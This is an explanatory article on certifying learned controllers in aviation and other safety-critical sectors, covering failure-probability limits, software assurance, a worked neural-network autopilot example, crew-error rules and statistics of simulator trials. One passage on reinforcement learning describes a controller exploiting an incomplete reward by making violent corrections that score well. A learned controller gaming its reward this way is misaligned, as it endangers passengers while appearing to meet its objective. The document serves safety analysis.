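# Certifying learned autonomous controllers in safety-critical systems: error tolerance and testing

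## What certifying a controller means, and what learning changes

Certification is the formal finding, by a public authority or under its rules, that a product meets its safety requirements. Aircraft, road vehicles, nuclear plants and medical devices need some form of it before they may operate. Each has a controller, which turns measurements into actions. For example, an autopilot reads the height and moves the elevator, a reactor protection system reads the temperature and drops the control rods, and a driver watches the road and brakes. The controller may be software or a person, such as a pilot, driver or nurse, who is called the operator.

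Engineers have traditionally written software controllers as explicit rules. Developers of a learned controller instead fit its behaviour to data or rewards during training, usually by adjusting the weights of a neural network. Certification methods were developed for systems with rules that a reviewer can read and operators who can step in when equipment malfunctions, but a learned controller that runs unsupervised has neither.

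### Who certifies what

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issue type certificates for civil aircraft designs. The manufacturer proposes how it will show that the design complies with each rule, carries out the analyses and tests, and asks the authority to find the design compliant. Each aircraft built to the design then needs its own airworthiness certificate.

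European car regulation works similarly. A national authority grants type approval after a technical service has tested the vehicle, and the other member states accept that approval. The United States relies on self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its cars meet the federal safety standards and sells them without advance approval from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The agency buys and tests samples afterwards, investigates defects and can order recalls.

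A nuclear licence covers a particular plant on a particular site, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also licenses individual reactor operators. The US Food and Drug Administration clears most moderate-risk medical devices by comparing them with a device already legally on the market. The riskiest devices need full approval, with their own evidence of safety and effectiveness.

For a novel controller, these arrangements differ mainly in when outsiders see the evidence. An aviation authority sees it before the aircraft carries passengers, whereas a US car regulator may first see it after a crash.

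### How rare a malfunction must be

Large transport aeroplanes have the clearest scale linking the severity of a malfunction to how often it is allowed to occur. Its legal text is section 25.1309 of the US aviation regulations (14 CFR 25.1309), which took its current form with the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule in force since September 26 of that year. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular (AC 25.1309-1B), gives the working detail and describes one acceptable way to comply. Both concern failure conditions, which are effects on the aircraft or on people that one or more failures or errors cause or help to cause, taking into account the phase of flight and the weather.

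| Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less, but above 10⁻⁵ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, distress and possibly injuries in the cabin | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less, but above 10⁻⁷ |
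| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too burdened to be reliable, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less, but above 10⁻⁹ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

Each probability is an average, calculated by dividing the number of times engineers expect the condition to occur over the life of the whole fleet by the fleet's total flying hours. An applicant may not use this averaging to understate a risk. For example, if a function matters only at landing, the limit applies to each flight, regardless of how long the cruise lasts. Because data on component failures are seldom precise, the FAA can accept a calculated probability up to three times the stated limit in the two most severe classes.

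The figure of one in a billion was rather improvised. In the 1960s the British Civil Aviation Authority, preparing to certify Concorde, assumed about one severe accident per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of those to aircraft systems. This set a limit of one in ten million hours for all catastrophic system failures. Adding up every hazard to check it against that total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each a hundredth of the total: 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values because aircraft designed under it have had an acceptable record in service. It does not treat the values as accident-rate goals, and a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough where experience indicates that the condition can occur.

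Under a separate rule, no single failure may result in a catastrophic failure condition, however unlikely that failure is. Designers must assume that any one element, component or connection can fail on any flight, and must show that the aircraft survives. One of the narrow exceptions covers failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree will not happen, and applicants may not use probabilities to argue that a failure qualifies. Failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent are treated as one failure, so two computers on one power supply may count as a single component.

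Requiring two failures instead of one helps less if the first, such as the loss of a safety monitor, can go unnoticed for months. Until 2024, as the FAA acknowledged, US rules did not prevent certification of an aeroplane that had such a latent failure and was one more fault away from disaster. The revised rule requires designers to eliminate latent failures where practical. Where two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay latent for more than one flight, the summed probability of the latent failures may not exceed 1 in 1,000, and the chance of the second failure must still be remote. If the latent failure is present one time in a thousand, the second may occur only about once in a million hours, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ gives the required 10⁻⁹.

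### One function, from hazard to evidence

The following example uses an autopilot function that holds an assigned height. The grades and failure rates are illustrative, but the steps are those of a normal assessment.

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, before they know how the function will be built. They work out what happens in each phase of flight if the function stops or does the wrong thing, with and without a warning. For an autopilot, they might grade three failure conditions as follows: disconnecting with an alarm is minor, settling at the wrong height without warning is major, and pushing the nose hard down close to the ground is catastrophic. The minor grade already includes some human credit, a reduction in the assumed severity because the engineers expect the pilots to respond correctly.

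The grade sets the permitted probability, which is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for the hard nose-down command. The single-failure rule also excludes any design that relies on one computer, however reliable. Suppose the designers install two channels and let the elevator move only when both agree. If a dangerous fault occurs in each channel once in 100,000 hours, and the faults are independent, the probability that both channels fail during the same one-hour flight is about 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the limit. But if both channels read the same height sensor, and a fault in that sensor alone could produce the nose-down command, the design breaks the single-failure rule even if the sensor fails only once in a hundred billion hours.

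The same grade also sets how rigorously the manufacturer must develop the hardware and software. To verify the design, engineers use a failure modes and effects analysis to trace how each part's failure would affect the system, and a fault tree to trace the nose-down command back to every combination of causes. They use a common mode analysis to look for anything that could make both channels fail at once, such as a maintenance mistake or a flaw in a shared specification. Tests in simulators, on the ground and in flight check whether the effects the engineers assumed are correct.

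If both channels run the same software, any mistake in it is present in both, so the multiplication above is not valid.

### Why software has no failure rate of its own

Engineers estimate hardware failure rates by running many identical parts, such as relays, and recording how many break. Software does not wear out, but a programming mistake is in every copy from the first day and takes effect whenever the input that triggers it arrives. Engineers could estimate a software failure rate by treating the arrival of such inputs as random, but no test programme comes near a billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years.

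Engineers usually can't test every case either. The FAA accepts exhaustive testing for simple systems. For complex or highly integrated ones, it considers such testing impossible because nobody can determine all the states the system may enter, or impractical because it would take too many tests. Applicants may instead use development assurance, which is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that they have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. The more severe the possible effect of an error, the more rigorous this work has to be.

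For airborne software, the standard form of that work is DO-178, a document from the US standards body RTCA. It first appeared in 1981, and the current version, DO-178C, dates from 2011, according to RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* describes it as a set of objectives for each software life-cycle process, activities that satisfy those objectives, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been met. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) treats it as one acceptable means of compliance but not the only one, though a manufacturer that chooses it must follow every part that applies.

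Certification depends mostly on two ideas, the first of which is traceability. Developers refine each system requirement into software requirements, then into more detailed ones, then into code and tests. They must be able to trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement. Code that can't be traced to a requirement is suspect because it does something nobody specified.

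The second idea is structural coverage. Developers write their tests from the requirements, without looking at the code, and then measure which parts of the code those tests exercised. A part that no test reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that should not be there. How much coverage the standard demands depends on the failure condition to which the software could contribute:

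- Level A (catastrophic): the tests must show that each individual condition in a decision can by itself change the outcome, a criterion known as modified condition/decision coverage.
- Level B (hazardous): every decision must come out both true and false.
- Level C (major): every statement must run at least once.
- Level D (minor) has no structural coverage objective, and Level E software, which has no safety effect, lies outside the objectives altogether.

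Level A reflects a judgement that people who work as carefully as it requires, on code they can read, leave few dangerous mistakes behind. It does not mean that anyone has measured a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. The judgement is defensible for handwritten software because a mistake in behaviour comes from a mistake in some line of code that a reviewer can find.

### A controller made of ten numbers

Now replace the height-hold program with about the smallest neural network that can do the job. Let *e* be the number of metres by which the aircraft is below its assigned height, and *u* the nose-up command in degrees. The network has three neurons, each of which multiplies *e* by a weight, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero. The output is a weighted sum of the three. Counting the output's own constant, which is zero here, that makes ten numbers, and suppose training ends with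 this:

*u* = 0.1 · max(0, *e*) − 0.1 · max(0, −*e*) − 0.3 · max(0, *e* − 60)

The training data come from flights in which an experienced pilot stayed within 50 metres of the target height. Over that range the third term is exactly zero, and the network does what the pilot did. It pitches the aircraft two degrees nose up when it is 20 metres low, and four degrees nose down when it is 40 metres high. The network also matches the pilot perfectly on test data held back from the same flights.

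Then a strong downdraught leaves the aircraft 100 metres low. The first term gives +10 and the third gives −12, so the network commands two degrees nose *down*. Beyond 90 metres the command has the wrong sign, and the error grows with the distance.

The third neuron is left over from the random numbers with which training began. Training by gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to its influence on the errors in the data. This neuron had no influence on any of them, so nothing corrected it. (Some training methods also penalise large weights, which would have shrunk it without anyone noticing it was there.)

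A programmer who wanted the same bad behaviour would have to write a rule that subtracts something from the command when the aircraft is more than 60 metres low. That rule would trace to no requirement, and a reviewer would ask about it. If no test put the aircraft that low, the coverage report would show a branch that never ran. In the network, the rule is three numbers in a table. The code around the table is a short loop that multiplies, adds and compares with zero, and it traces to a requirement to evaluate the network.

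A single test is enough for complete structural coverage. At *e* = 20 the first neuron is positive and the other two are negative, so both outcomes of the comparison occur in one run. The comparison has only one condition, so this test meets even the Level A criterion. The test would also meet it with almost any other ten numbers in the controller, including numbers that would crash the aircraft. Coverage measures the code, which is the same in good and bad controllers. DO-178C has a category for data kept apart from the code, parameter data items, which developers are expected to verify against requirements. But no requirement specifies or rules out a value of −0.3 for the last weight. In *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems*, a master's thesis on military aviation, Capdevila Llompart (2023) likewise argues that conventional assurance does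 not fit software whose behaviour comes from data.

If a controller has only one input, an engineer could catch the fault by plotting the output. A controller with ten inputs, each with a hundred possible settings, has 10²⁰ input combinations, which is too many to plot. Its commands also affect which inputs it receives next.

Nothing in the aircraft broke at 100 metres. The sensor measured the height correctly, the processor made no calculation errors, and the elevator moved as commanded. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a component no longer functions as intended, and an error as a wrong action or omission by flight crew or maintenance staff, or a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. Errors can cause failures but do not count as failures. By these definitions, the nose-down command has to be an error, but it is hard to say who made it. The requirement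 was sound, the code was a faithful implementation, and the training procedure minimised the quantity its designers specified. Any mistake was in the choice of training flights, and DO-178C has no objective for judging whether a body of data is sufficient.

Adding redundant channels does not help either, since three computers running this network will all output the same wrong command. Three networks trained separately on the same flights might output different commands, but none would have been trained on situations missing from those flights.

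Failure conditions and their limits still apply to a learned controller, because a failure condition describes what happens to the aircraft, whatever software it runs. The FAA notes that a system with very complex software can still have malfunctions that are easy to list. Its example is a device that predicts wind shear, whose potential failures are false alerts, misleading information and the loss of the ability to predict. An assessor can grade "commands nose down near the ground" as catastrophic and hold it to the same limit whether the controller is a neural network or a handwritten program. But a learned controller lacks the evidence that used to come from reading the code, tracing it and measuring its test coverage, and standards bodies are now trying to write a substitute.

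### How a controller learned, and whether it has stopped

The height-hold network is an example of supervised learning, in which the data pair each input with the answer the controller should give. Engineers can therefore check such a controller by comparing its output with known answers on examples it has not seen. This check is informative only where they have examples. It also treats each input separately, whereas a controller in service acts on the results of its own earlier commands, so small errors can carry it into states that the pilot who supplied the data never visited.

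In reinforcement learning, the controller tries actions, normally in a simulator, and training strengthens whatever earns more of a numerical reward. This is useful where nobody knows the best action, but the reward formula and the simulator must then capture the requirements. A reward for staying close to the assigned height, with no term for passenger comfort or structural load, may produce violent corrections that score very well. A simulator that understates turbulence leaves the same kind of gap as the flights that never strayed beyond 50 metres, and the gap is harder to spot because the data look plentiful. Since reinforcement learning supplies no correct commands to compare against, testers have to judge whole flights by their outcomes.

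Either sort of controller can be a frozen model, one that no longer changes once the authority has approved it. Freezing does not make the weights easier to interpret, but it gives the authority a fixed network to certify. Every aircraft of the type flies with the network that engineers tested, and the same input yields the same command on each of them.

A controller that keeps learning in service has no fixed version. For any modification to a certificated aeroplane, the FAA expects at least an assessment of how the change affects the existing safety assessment, even if the conclusion is that the existing one still applies. A controller that adjusts its weights on every flight would need that assessment after every flight, or an advance demonstration covering every set of weights it could reach. Aircraft that were identical when they left the factory would also come to behave differently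 as they met different weather, so safe flight hours on one would be weak evidence about the safety of another.

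## How certification rules specify and test tolerance of operator error

Engineers who grade an autopilot disconnection as minor assume that a pilot will hear the alarm and fly the aircraft by hand. In the US rules, the safety assessment under section 25.1309 uses that expected response to grade the failure condition, and section 25.1302 requires the flight deck to help the crew avoid errors and recover from them. Neither section specifies how often the crew may respond incorrectly.

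### What section 25.1302 requires

The current text is in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, as *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*. The FAA added it to the design standards for large aeroplanes with a final rule of the same title (2013), seven years after EASA adopted matching requirements. Accident analyses had identified crew performance and error as significant factors in most accidents involving these aeroplanes, and an advisory committee had concluded that flight-deck design contributes to the errors. Regulators used to accept design features known to lead to mistakes, assuming that training or procedures would compensate. The FAA now considers that approach often inappropriate, according to its advisory circular on the rule, also called *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) (AC 25.1302-1).

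The rule covers equipment that pilots use from their seats. The applicant must show that a qualified crew trained on that equipment can safely perform every task it involves when using it in combination with everything else on the flight deck.

Paragraph (a) requires the controls and information needed for those tasks. Under paragraph (b), both must be clear, suitably precise, and accessible in the time the task allows. Too much precision can also be a fault because it makes a display harder to read. Where safety depends on it, the equipment must also show pilots the effects of their actions so that, for example, a pilot who turns the wrong knob can see the target heading change.

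Paragraph (c) requires the equipment's behaviour to be "predictable and unambiguous" and the crew to be able to intervene in a way that suits the task. The FAA takes this to mean that pilots can know what a system is doing and why, though they need not know its code. For example, an autopilot may respond differently to the same selection in different modes, so its displays should show which mode is active and what the autopilot will do next. The ten-number network in the previous section would break this rule once the aircraft was 100 metres too low, because it would lower the nose instead of raising it. A simulator trial would reveal this only if it took the aircraft that far from its assigned height.

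The FAA does not apply paragraph (c) to what it calls automatic systems, which need little or no human interaction. Its examples are digital engine controls and yaw dampers, which run by themselves or have only an on-off switch. The exemption makes sense for a yaw damper, because other design rules cover it. But it also weakens the requirement for behaviour the crew can predict as a system needs the crew less. A learned controller built to run without supervision might fall outside paragraph (c).

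Paragraph (d) starts from the premise that well-trained crews using well-designed equipment will still make errors. "To the extent practicable", the equipment must give them means to manage the errors that one can reasonably expect in service. The FAA accepts one or more of the following:

- The crew can detect the error or recover from it, for example with an undo function.
- The crew can see the effects of the error and still continue to a safe landing.
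- A switch guard, interlock or confirmation step discourages the error.
- The system's own logic catches the error or stops it from having a dangerous effect.

Reasonably expected errors are those that crews have made with comparable equipment or that a specialist could predict from general knowledge of human performance. They include deliberate acts in good faith, such as ignoring a valid alert because the same alert has often been false. The FAA treats that error as a possible design fault.

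An alert helps the crew recover from an error only if it points to that error. A take-off configuration warning does this by indicating that the crew have set something wrongly. If a pilot accidentally switches off a hydraulic pump, however, the low-pressure alert may look like a pump failure, and the crew may find their mistake only when they work through the checklist. In many cases the equipment cannot detect an error because it has no information about what the pilot intended. For example, an autopilot cannot distinguish a wrongly entered height from a correct one.

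The words "to the extent practicable" refer to both cost and the work of flying. Enough guards on the engine shutdown switch would prevent accidental operation, but they might also keep a crew with an engine fire from shutting the engine down in time. Crews may also find ways around protections that hinder their daily work. In principle, paragraph (d) therefore allows a design with only a partial defence against a foreseeable error if every better defence would cost too much or create a new danger.

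### What the rule leaves out

Paragraph (d) does not apply to four kinds of error:

- errors of skill in controlling the aeroplane manually;
- errors that result from malicious intent;
- errors that result from recklessness, meaning a substantial disregard for safety;
- errors that result from violence or threats, including anything a pilot does under duress.

The exclusion of manual flying matters more than that of sabotage or hijacking, which few people would expect a designer to anticipate. The manual flying exclusion covers lapses of proficiency in controlling the flight path and attitude with the primary pitch, roll, yaw and thrust controls. The FAA considers existing requirements adequate for these lapses, and it does not want to make designers compensate for deficiencies in training or experience.

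Suppose an autopilot disconnects in turbulence. Section 25.1302 covers whether the pilots can tell that it has disconnected and whether a confusing mode display might lead them to press the wrong button. If a pilot then takes the controls and pulls the nose up too sharply, paragraph (d) does not cover that error. Other rules govern handling and stall warning, and licensing rules govern the pilot. But the one rule written for crew error does not require the applicant to show that the aircraft tolerates a clumsy takeover, even though many human credits depend on the pilot taking over.

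The rule is also slow to affect the existing fleet. A manufacturer that modifies an older design need not meet it if the change is not significant or does not affect the area in question, or if compliance would add little safety or be impractical. According to the FAA's summary of comments in the final rule, the avionics maker Garmin observed that most certification projects modify aircraft already in service, and that very few wholly new aircraft had been through certification since Europe adopted its version of the rule.

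### How a manufacturer shows compliance

The aircraft maker Cessna objected that the criteria were highly subjective and would lead authorities, and even offices of the same authority, to disagree. The FAA answered that such disagreements come from having no criteria, and that the methods would improve with experience. Its circular describes several methods, which applicants usually combine.

| Method | What the applicant provides | Main weakness |
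|---|---|---|
| Statement of similarity | A comparison with an approved system that has a good record on crew error | Features that worked on two separate aircraft may conflict on one flight deck |
| Design description | Drawings, layouts and the design philosophy | Seldom sufficient alone |
| Analysis | A calculation or task study without test subjects, such as lines of sight from the pilot's seat | The FAA may ask for proof that the method is valid |
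| Mock-up | A full-size static model, used for example to check that people between 1.58 and 1.91 metres tall can reach every control | Nothing on it functions |
| Simulator | Crews flying realistic scenarios, including failures | Results depend on how well it reproduces the flight deck and the tasks |
| Flight test | Crews using the equipment in the air | The most realistic method, but with the least control over conditions, and some failures are too dangerous to stage |

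The FAA expects more scrutiny of a feature the more novel, complex or interconnected it is. The FAA also distinguishes evaluations from tests. An applicant may carry out an evaluation on unfinished equipment, generally without an FAA official present, whereas a test requires equipment that conforms to the final design, and an official attends.

None of these methods has a numerical pass mark. According to the circular, no validated method can reliably predict the probability of crew errors or every sequence of events those errors may start, and it is not feasible to set criteria for error frequency. The applicant and the authority also have to interpret the results. If the crews make no errors, the scenarios may have been too simple. If they make errors, the design may need to change, but the scenarios may also have been unreasonably hard or the crews undertrained.

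Authorities have differed over when to make that decision. In Europe, applicants demonstrate most of their compliance during development, on equipment that is still changing, and EASA gives partial credit along the way. The FAA has preferred to keep the right to evaluate the final, fully conforming flight deck. In extreme cases, the finding could depend on one test at the end, when a redesign would be most expensive. The US, European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities, who work together as the Certification Authorities for Large Transport Aircraft (CATA), settled on a common position in *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flight crew* (2018). Under this position, they generally do not accept a strategy based on a single final test, and they may count representative results from unfinished equipment.

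### Whom to put in the simulator

CATA also rejects trials with only one crew, because people differ too much. It sets the minimum at three to five crews, which may include one from the authority, and recommends as many as practicable. Test designers write scenarios with triggers, such as a system failure or a request from air traffic control, that are likely to bring out errors and misunderstandings. The crews must not know which failures are coming.

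Trained observers record whether the crew succeeded, along with any hesitation, odd strategies, slow responses and what the pilots say to each other. They then interview the pilots without suggesting answers. Questionnaires alone are not enough because pilots do not notice all of their own errors, and workload ratings can miss a pilot who is comfortable but misunderstands the automation.

The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), a trade body, gives more detailed advice on selecting pilots in *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025). It is one of two non-binding GAMA guides that followed from recommendations made after the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. For certification tests, GAMA ranks ordinary line pilots first and development test pilots last. Early in development the order is roughly the reverse, because a test pilot can cope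 with an immature design and explain what is wrong with it. GAMA advises against using anyone who helped develop the design or write the scenarios as a test subject.

The sample should include some pilots with close to the minimum hours for the aircraft type and others with more than 3,000, because people with different experience make different errors. GAMA recommends a mix of captains and first officers, and suggests taking both members of a crew from the same airline so that a clash between two companies' procedures is not mistaken for a design fault. Pilots from two or three language backgrounds are useful in a trial of labels, but very short and very tall pilots matter more when testing whether controls are within reach.

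All participants need training beforehand, so that observers can rule out ignorance as the cause of an error. But training that focuses on one failure will lead the crew to expect it. GAMA also warns against using the same line pilots too often. Repeated emergencies are tiring and can reduce their confidence, and a response learned for the test aircraft may be wrong in the one they fly at work. Cost, confidentiality and availability limit the sample further.

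These precautions make the trial more realistic, but the test crew have still trained recently and know they are being observed. In normal service, a crew halfway through a routine night flight may not have seen the failure for years.

### Predicting errors on paper

Many errors will never show up in a trial with so few crews. GAMA's other guide, *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), describes how to look for them systematically. A team, which needs knowledge of human factors, flying, system design and system safety, lists the crew's tasks and goes through a catalogue of possible errors for each. One published catalogue has eleven entries, including failing to do the task, doing it too early or too late, doing too much or too little of it, using the wrong control and misreading information.

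For example, a pilot flying over hills might need to set the autopilot to a height of 2,000 metres but turn the knob the wrong way, to 1,000 metres. The team first describes what would happen with no defence against the error. The aircraft would descend into a hillside, which rates as catastrophic on the same scale engineers use for failure conditions.

Next, the team lists the mitigations. The selected height appears on a display, the other pilot is supposed to check it, and a terrain warning sounds if both pilots miss the error. For each mitigation, the team must give reasons to believe that it will be working, that the crew can use it in time without exceptional skill, and that it will produce the claimed outcome. The team then describes the flight again with the mitigations included. The crew notice the wrong height or respond to the warning, climb, and continue with extra work and a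 reduced safety margin. The team grades this outcome as major.

GAMA recommends accepting an error in normal conditions if its worst effect with mitigations is no worse than major. If the effect is still hazardous or catastrophic after the applicant has considered every practicable mitigation, the applicant may argue that the design makes the error too unlikely to be "reasonably expected in service". A differently shaped control or a confirmation step could support that argument. Time pressure, boredom, similar controls side by side and having to monitor automation would weaken it. The method gives a yes-or-no answer rather than an error rate.

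This method can systematically find dangerous errors before the hardware exists, and it can cover far more tasks than a simulator campaign. But the mitigations it counts may depend entirely on people. In the example, all three work only if a pilot sees or hears something and acts correctly. GAMA recommends assessing one error at a time, so the analysis may not include the case where the first pilot selects the wrong height and the second fails to check it.

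The method is also least definite about crew errors made in response to an equipment failure, where credit for human action is most important. GAMA recommends no acceptable severity for these errors, because the failure already has its own severity. It refers the applicant to section 25.1309(c), which requires timely information for the crew and a design that minimises errors that could create further hazards.

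### How other sectors credit the operator

Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the injuries could be, how often the driving situation arises, and how easily the driver or other people involved can avoid harm. This last rating, controllability, has four classes: C0 (controllable in general), C1 (at least 99% of drivers can usually avoid harm), C2 (at least 90%) and C3 (fewer than 90%). The three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, which runs from A to D and sets how rigorous the development must be. For an event with the worst injuries in a common situation, C3 leads to level D, C2 to level C and C1 to level B, so claiming that nearly all drivers can avoid harm lowers the required rigour by two levels. In a car with no driver, a controllability rating could be based only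 on what other road users do.

Nuclear designers first consider how much time the operator has to act. The US standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets the minimum times they must allow for operators to diagnose an event and carry out each action. If an action is needed sooner, the plant must perform it automatically. German practice generally does not rely on manual action in the first thirty minutes. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review guide, NUREG-0711, applicants identify the human actions that matter most to safety, then use a realistic simulator to validate that trained crews can perform them in the time available.

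More time makes an operator more likely to succeed, but even with half an hour, an operator can misread the situation and close the wrong valve. Nuclear risk assessments therefore also assign probabilities to such errors, using reference tables, simulator data and expert judgement. The FAA is more sceptical of these figures, but an applicant may try a quantitative approach if it can show that the approach is valid.

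IEC 61511, the standard for automatic safety systems in process plants such as refineries, lets assessors claim that a protective layer in the ordinary control system reduces risk by a factor of at most ten. The same cap applies to an alarm that comes through that system and relies on an operator. In effect, the assessor must assume that the alarm and the operator together will fail at least one time in ten, even if the training records are good. To claim a larger reduction, the plant needs equipment that meets the standard's stricter requirements.

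Medical-device rules are closest to section 25.1302. IEC 62366, the international standard on usability, requires manufacturers to identify situations in which a use error could cause harm, test prototypes with users, and then evaluate the finished interface. Like the aviation rule, it excludes deliberate misuse that no reasonable design could prevent. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance concentrates on critical tasks, in which an error could seriously harm someone. Manufacturers select these tasks by the severity of the harm because the probability of a use error is hard to estimate. The guidance recommends testing at least fifteen participants from each distinct group of users, such as nurses or patients at home. Testers investigate why each error happened and whether a design change would prevent it.

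These approaches fail in different ways. A minimum response time prevents designers from assuming exceptionally fast reactions, but it does not account for wrong decisions. A cap is crude but does not depend on anyone's confidence in the operator. The car standard's percentages are the easiest to compare with test results, and the second example below shows that they compare poorly.

### A hundred times over the limit

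Suppose a fault can make the autopilot gradually lower the nose. If nobody intervenes, the aircraft hits the ground. The engineers expect the pilots to notice, disconnect the autopilot and recover, so they classify the failure condition as major. A major condition is allowed to occur at most once per 100,000 flight hours (10⁻⁵ per hour).

Now suppose that crews fail to correct the fault on one occasion in 100. The probability of a catastrophe is then

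10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour,

or one in 10 million hours. The limit for catastrophic conditions is one in a billion, so this design exceeds it a hundredfold, although 99% of crews do what the engineers expected. To stay within the limit, crews could miss no more than

10⁻⁹ / 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁴,

or one occasion in 10,000. By grading the condition as major instead of catastrophic, the engineers have implicitly claimed that the crew reduce the risk by a factor of 10,000. The process industry's cap for an alarm and its operator is ten. Two pilots with a well-rehearsed drill may deserve more credit than one person in a control room full of alarms, but it would take good evidence to justify a thousand times more.

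The example is deliberately severe in assuming that the fault occurs as often as the rule permits and that every missed correction destroys the aircraft. Many real faults are rarer, and a crew who miss the first sign often have another chance to respond.

The grade also affects the design and the software requirements. The ban on catastrophic single failures no longer applies to a condition graded as major, so the designers may rely on one sensor. The software that could cause the condition drops from Level A to the less demanding Level C. In the workshop slides *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards*, Rose (2024) describes the same chain, in which the design depends on the severity, and an assumption about the crew determines the severity. He adds that assessors list assumptions because they have some doubt about them. If it never occurs to anyone that the crew might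 see something different from what the engineers imagine, nobody lists or checks the assumption.

### What twenty successes show

The manufacturer could test the assumption in a simulator, but a small trial could not establish the failure rate of at most 0.01% that the first example requires. Suppose 20 crews face the fault and all 20 correct it. If the true failure rate were 14%, the chance of 20 successes in a row would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence, the trial would therefore show only that crews fail less than about 14% of the time.

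Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a single failure. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, a run that long would still have only about a 5% chance of being free of failures (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If each trial lasted an hour, one simulator would have to run day and night for more than three years. Each crew could take part only once, since the fault would not surprise them a second time.

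Twenty crews is already a large number. With five successes out of five, the upper limit on the failure rate is 45%, and with three out of three it is 63%. With fifteen out of fifteen, the smallest group size that the US medical-device guidance recommends, it is 18%.

The figure of 20 has a real counterpart in ISO 26262, where an informative note accepts 20 valid trials, all successful, as adequate evidence for class C2. According to the note, these trials demonstrate 85% controllability, which is below the 90% that defines the class. Supporting 90% at the same confidence would take 29 successes in a row. For C1, according to the note, a test may not be feasible because it would need so many participants. The same calculation gives about 300. Carmakers are therefore less likely to have tested C1 than C2, even though C1 allows the larger reduction in rigour.

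### The case for present practice

Human factors specialists can reply that the trials were never meant for the purpose these calculations assume. GAMA says the goal is to understand an error from the conditions that led to it through to its outcome, and expressly not to derive statistics on error probability. Small trials work well for that goal. If a display misleads one crew in three, the chance that at least one of five crews will be misled is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%. The observers may also learn from the crews who succeed, because a pilot who reaches for the wrong switch and stops has revealed the flaw without making the error.

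The Food and Drug Administration's figure of fifteen comes from the same reasoning. Its guidance cites research on a software product in which groups of fifteen users found at least 90% of the known usability problems. Designers can correct such a problem for every later user without knowing exactly how often it would have caused harm.

The argument is sound for common flaws but much weaker for rare ones. If a flaw misleads one crew in 100, a trial with five crews has only a 5% chance of revealing it, and the first example showed that a miss rate of one in 100 is enough to exceed the limit. The authority can learn almost nothing from small trials about miss rates between one in 100 and one in 10,000, the range that determines whether the human credit was justified.

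Service history is supposed to fill that gap. Millions of flights expose equipment to more crews, fatigue and distraction than any trial could. GAMA calls service experience one of the most valuable sources of information about crew errors and recommends that designers study incident databases and other manufacturers' fleets as well as their own. Manufacturers can then use a statement of similarity to apply that experience to the next design. The good safety record of large aeroplanes is evidence that this cycle of trials, service and correction has worked, even though no single step measures how often crews fail.

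How quickly service experience exposes a bad assumption depends on how often the fault occurs and how often crews miss it. If a fleet flies 10 million hours a year and the fault in the first example occurs at its permitted rate, crews will face it about 100 times a year. If they miss one occasion in 100, there will be a catastrophe about once a year on average. The manufacturer will soon learn that the assumption was wrong, but probably from an accident. Reports of slow or confused recoveries could give an earlier warning if crews file them and someone connects them. GAMA points out that a lack of operational data does not mean that an error cannot happen, because crews may have made it without anyone recording it correctly, or at all.

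The defence is therefore strongest when the crew must catch similar errors in the new design and the old one. A learned autopilot could keep its predecessor's displays, switches and alarms, and a statement of similarity about them would be accurate, but its errors could still be new. Pilots have practised responding to the alarm that sounds when an older autopilot disconnects, whereas the network in the previous section gives a smooth, plausible command in the wrong direction and raises no alarm. The predecessor's service record would contain few cases, if any, of crews catching such an error.

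## Experiments on people who monitor automation

An assessor who claims credit for human oversight assumes that a person will notice an error and correct it in time. Psychologists have tested versions of that assumption since the 1940s, and much of the recent work builds on *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses process plants and cockpits. Bainbridge observed that designers who distrust the operator automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Most of those tasks involve watching for rare faults and taking over when one occurs.

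Monitoring automation and taking over from it both become harder as the automation improves. Manual skill fades without use, so a former expert may overcorrect and make the process oscillate, then be unable to tell whether the fault or the correction is the cause. Operators also tend to take over when something unusual is wrong, which demands more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. A monitor who must act within seconds has had no such preparation. She also reported a concern that the first monitors, who had once run their plants manually, were relying on skills their successors would never acquire.

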